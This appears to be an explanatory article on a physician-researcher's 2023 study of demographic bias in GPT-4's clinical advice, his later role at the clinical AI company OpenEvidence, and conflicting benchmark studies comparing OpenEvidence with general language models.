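The finding about invented patients has held up best. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes a similar test on 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of them. About half of real heart failure patients are men, but 901 of the 1,000 that GPT-4 invented were men. The later GPT-4o did somewhat better, producing too many men for 11 conditions and too many women for the other four. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* reports racial bias in all seven models it tested by having them generate patient records for 20 diseases. Most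 of the models produced too many Black patients with HIV, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia.

The largest test of treatment advice appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varied the patient's race, income, housing and sexuality, among other details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models were more likely to recommend CT and MRI scans for patients described as rich. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often than the cases justified.

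The newer study supports the 2023 study's general claim that a patient's demographic label can change the care a model recommends. It also complicates the idea that models simply offer Black patients less care, because the models it tested sometimes recommended too much. It is the better guide to how widespread the problem is because it used 1,000 cases instead of 19.

Researchers have since applied the same design to newer models. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight versions of each published case, one for every combination of race and sex. Those models are already less capable than the best available in late 2026.

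### What the authors asked for

Zack and his colleagues wanted developers and hospitals to test language models for bias in each intended medical use before deployment. Their results show why a single general test would not be enough, since GPT-4 could rank pulmonary embolism first among diagnoses for everyone and still recommend different scans by race in other cases. Alsentzer said in the hospital's press release that people already evaluated other machine learning models in medicine for each use.

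They also suggested reducing bias by training models on curated medical data and correcting them with feedback from clinicians. In 2023 outsiders could make such corrections only to open models. Better prompts were another possibility, despite the failures in the first test. In the *Nature Medicine* study, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, a useful improvement, though much bias remained.

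Finally, they asked for monitoring after deployment. They doubted that a clinician checking the output, the safeguard companies often cite when people worry about medical AI, could spot this kind of error. A doctor who reads a single plan without a scan cannot tell whether the model would have recommended a scan for a White patient with the same symptoms. Detecting a gap like 34% versus 43% requires counting recommendations across many patients.

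## Chief Medical Officer of OpenEvidence

When Zack tested GPT-4 for bias, he was already an unpaid clinical consultant to Xyla, the company behind OpenEvidence, according to the paper's declaration of interests. Xyla had also paid fees to his co-authors Eric Lehman, Mirac Suzgun and Emily Alsentzer, and had given Lehman equity. Zack, then an oncology fellow in San Francisco, may have come to work with computer scientists at MIT and Stanford through Xyla.

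A company building a specialised medical tool could benefit from unfavourable findings about GPT-4. According to the declaration, Xyla had no role in the study. The team also published its code, its cases and GPT-4's raw answers, so other researchers can check the results.

Company documents connect the names Xyla and OpenEvidence. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) refers to "Xyla Inc. and its affiliates, including OpenEvidence", and Apple's App Store page for *OpenEvidence* lists Xyla as the provider. In its May 2025 terms of use, OpenEvidence (2025) instead used the name OpenEvidence Inc., a Delaware company. Xyla was almost certainly the corporate name behind the product when Zack consulted for it. The business has since either renamed itself or moved the product into a second company.

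### Leaving the tenure track

At the HLTH conference in autumn 2025, Zack said that OpenEvidence's mission had attracted him about two years earlier, according to Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals*. He liked that it aimed to make clinical practice better and "not simply 'more efficient'", and that it was free.

He was chief medical officer by the time of that conference. He probably went full-time at OpenEvidence between finishing his fellowship in 2024 and the conference, and certainly before May 2026, when The ASCO Post asked him why. He said he had long imagined himself as a tenured professor and was excited about his faculty post at UCSF. But while collaborating with OpenEvidence, he said, he saw that it was changing how doctors practise as well as publishing papers, which he found "incredibly compelling".

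Zack says the job still includes mentoring and thinking about research and product quality. The time he once spent writing grants now goes to health systems, medical societies and publishers. The product depends on the publishers' articles. He was still speaking for the company as its chief medical officer in late July 2026.

OpenEvidence was worth $6 billion in October 2025 and $12 billion the following July, according to the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Even the company's own estimates of its reach vary. Currier, writing on an ethics blog, quotes an NBC News report in which company representatives said in May 2026 that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively used it. Two months later, *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) gave a company estimate of 40%.

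### From a question to a cited answer

Zack described the company's starting point to Healthcare Brew as "information retrieval". Before answering, OpenEvidence searches a chosen collection that includes articles licensed from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network, cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and material from PubMed and US health agencies. A general language model answers from its training data, which could include Reddit as well as *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

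Suppose a doctor asks how to treat an uncomplicated urinary tract infection in a 30-year-old woman. In outline, a retrieval system would handle the question like this:

1. The software searches its collection for documents that match the question. It might find a treatment guideline, a trial comparing antibiotics and a review article.
2. It picks out the few passages that best cover the question between them.
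3. A language model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer, such as nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days, with a citation to the guideline.
4. The doctor can open the guideline and check that it recommends that drug at that dose.

Errors can occur at each step. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, who has tested these systems, told Palmer that they can retrieve the wrong references. A guideline on kidney infections and an outdated edition of the right guideline both use much of the same vocabulary. The model can also misstate a passage or cite one that does not answer the question, the kind of error GPT-4 made most often in the CORAL study.

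Other failures are harder to see. If the patient has poor kidney function and the doctor does not mention it, the system may recommend a drug that is wrong for her, with an accurate citation. The answer can also leave out things a good plan might include, such as a urine test and advice on when to come back. A doctor who checks the citation for nitrofurantoin will find it correct and may not notice what is missing.

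In July 2026 the company added EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade for the strength of the research behind it. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that it uses GRADE, an established framework for rating medical evidence. This should help a doctor tell a large trial from a handful of case reports. But a language model assigns the grade, so the grade can be wrong too, and a drug with strong evidence may still not suit a particular patient.

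### Free to doctors, paid for by advertisers

OpenEvidence checks each user's National Provider Identifier, the number that US clinicians use for billing, against other information such as state licences. Patients cannot use OpenEvidence. Zack says this is because diagnosis and treatment "should be between a physician and a patient", and he does not want the company to help cut the physician out. He also wants every US doctor to have access, including those whose employers would not pay for it.

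Advertising covers the cost. OpenEvidence says in its 2024 policy that its advertising and answer systems are completely unconnected, and that advertisers can never influence an answer. The policy also permits "contextual advertising", which usually means ads matched to what the user is reading. A question about a disease could therefore bring up an ad for a drug that treats it, next to an answer the advertiser did not influence. The policy requires clear labels on ads, but a labeled ad can still influence what a doctor prescribes.

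The company has more recently moved into hospitals. In March 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch added OpenEvidence to its electronic health record system, where clinicians can ask questions using their normal hospital login, according to UTMB (2026). On 4 December 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that the company was offering such systemwide deployments for free.

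### "Trust, but verify"

In August 2025, Zack gave a talk at the Mayo Clinic on using language models to manage the large volume of medical research. According to the learning objectives from Mayo Clinic (2025), he also covered how doctors' questions to OpenEvidence could reveal gaps in their knowledge and guide future research, and how to use AI in teaching without letting clinicians' skills decay.

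That autumn he summed up the company's approach as "trust, but verify". In May 2026 he told The ASCO Post that fluency and convenience were not enough and that doctors should be able to see the guideline, figure or flowchart behind an answer. He also argued that evidence-based medicine would begin to break down if AI companies did not support and credit the people who produce medical knowledge. As an officer of OpenEvidence, which sells this kind of product, he has a commercial interest in doctors and publishers agreeing with him.

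Zack expects doctors to memorise less and reason more. He said a community oncologist who treats many cancers cannot remember every therapy for each one, but still needs to understand the underlying biology and the individual patient. The March 2026 Physician Side Gigs podcast *Building Tech to Help (but Not Replace) Doctors* covered why he thinks AI will not replace physicians. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *The OpenEvidence Episode*, released on 20 May 2026, he stressed that good care depends on reasoning as well as correct answers, a theme that goes back to his 2022 case library. He also discussed how differing constraints around the world undermine the idea of a single right answer.

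He advised oncologists to approach AI with "neither blind trust nor blanket skepticism". He thinks they need to understand it even if they never use it, because their patients already use it.

Showing sources works well against invented references, but it does less to address the bias Zack studied in 2023, which a doctor cannot detect from a single answer, even a well-cited one. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, told Palmer that doctors can judge the accuracy of these systems because they are experts. That is plausible for errors within a doctor's own field, but doctors also use the tool for diseases they rarely see.

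### Losing to general models

Oermann's team published the most damaging test of OpenEvidence in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The first test was 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. Gemini got 97.4% right and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The second used 500 conversations from HealthBench, a test OpenAI wrote with physicians' help. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

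Peer reviewers objected that the general models' training data could have included the answers to these public tests. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal chatbot. Twelve physicians reviewed the answers, and three rated each one for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored highest, while OpenEvidence tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results.

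OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It said that the NYU researchers had asked to use its software in their own medical AI, that it had refused, and that the paper had then "coincidentally appeared". Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

The company's complaint about leaked answers is reasonable for the first two tests. HealthBench has another weakness, because language models score the answers and may give higher scores to those that resemble their own. Neither objection applies to the 100 NYU questions, which were not public and had their answers judged by physicians. Spichak interviewed two outside experts, Adam Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who both found that part the most convincing. Ghassemi added, however, that general models' more conversational style would give them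 an advantage with reviewers. OpenEvidence also complained that the team had not explained how it chose the questions, and the published supplement contains only a sample of them.

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, those researchers posted a preprint with the opposite result. Its lead author was Jean Feng of UCSF, where Zack has his adjunct post. Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and ease of verification.

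No one who wrote the preprint works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the roughly 600 questions, all from its own users, helped design and run the data collection, and paid the physician raters. Two of the five measures also reward exactly what the company built its product to do. The NYU study is more independent, but its questions tended to be short, while those in Feng's study were far longer. Feng and Oermann both thought such differences could explain the conflicting results.

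### The Stanford-Harvard study

A third group, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), asked how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. The July 2026 version of their paper, *First, do NOHARM*, uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists and other physicians rated a long list of possible actions. A system could lose marks by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needed.

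OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools did best, making potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools could have been due to chance, so the study supports this type of product but does not show that OpenEvidence is the best of the four.

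More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which is a problem for "trust, but verify" because a doctor cannot check the citation for missing advice. However, the scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing if an answer implied it without stating it.

The way researchers access a product may also affect its score. The NYU team had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand. Wu and colleagues tested some products both by hand and through a direct software connection, and the results by hand were always worse, though they ran the two tests at different times. The NYU scores could therefore understate what OpenEvidence's technology can do, although doctors also type their questions by hand.

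Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a GPT-5.4 chatbot for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. OpenEvidence (2026) highlighted the last group, announcing on 20 July that physicians had picked its tool more often than "all other external AI chatbots combined".

The result is good evidence that the product is popular, but it covers only about 200 case responses, and doctors may simply have picked a free tool they already used. The researchers found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans, and they had not designed the trial to rank the tools.

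The trial gives some support to Zack's view that physicians' judgement should stay central. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but they often left out good advice from GPT-5.4 and still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the chatbot. The doctors evidently knew things that were missing from the model's answers, but they were not very good at deciding when to follow its advice.

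### A perfect exam score

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The company released three new models for clinicians at the same time, so the June scores are for an older product.

Only weeks earlier, Nadler had dismissed such tests. He told Palmer that they compared models that had the answers in their training data with one whose makers had chosen to avoid them, and that the company would not give researchers access for multiple-choice benchmarks. If OpenEvidence also kept the answers out of Darwin's training data, the perfect score reflects a real gain in medical knowledge. The score alone cannot show whether it did, because the questions and answers are public. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts and list the correct answer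 among the options, whereas the doctor whose patient has a urinary infection must decide what to mention and notice what is missing.

### Patients and bias

Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors use OpenEvidence. Ghassemi told Spichak that there wasn't enough evidence to claim this for any such system. Rodman thought it was the wrong thing to expect of OpenEvidence, which he regards as a reference work. He uses it for simple lookups such as drug doses, and uses a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

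Nadler says he would welcome research on outcomes, and suggests comparing deaths, readmissions and medical errors at health systems that have adopted different tools. The free hospital rollout could make such comparisons easier. But hospitals that sign up early may differ from the others in staffing, money or patients, and researchers would have to separate those effects from the software's. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the models may change before a trial ends.

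There is even less evidence on bias. None of the tests described here was designed to measure whether OpenEvidence gives different answers when only the patient's race or gender changes, although Zack and his co-authors had called for such a test for every intended use of a medical language model. Using good sources does not rule out bias, because medical studies have often included too few women and minority patients, and the language model that writes the answer may have biases of its own.

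The 2023 method would transfer easily to OpenEvidence, and researchers could compare the citations as well as the advice. But they would need the company's cooperation, because the method takes thousands of queries, too many to type by hand. Nadler says OpenEvidence will grant researchers automated access "case by case".
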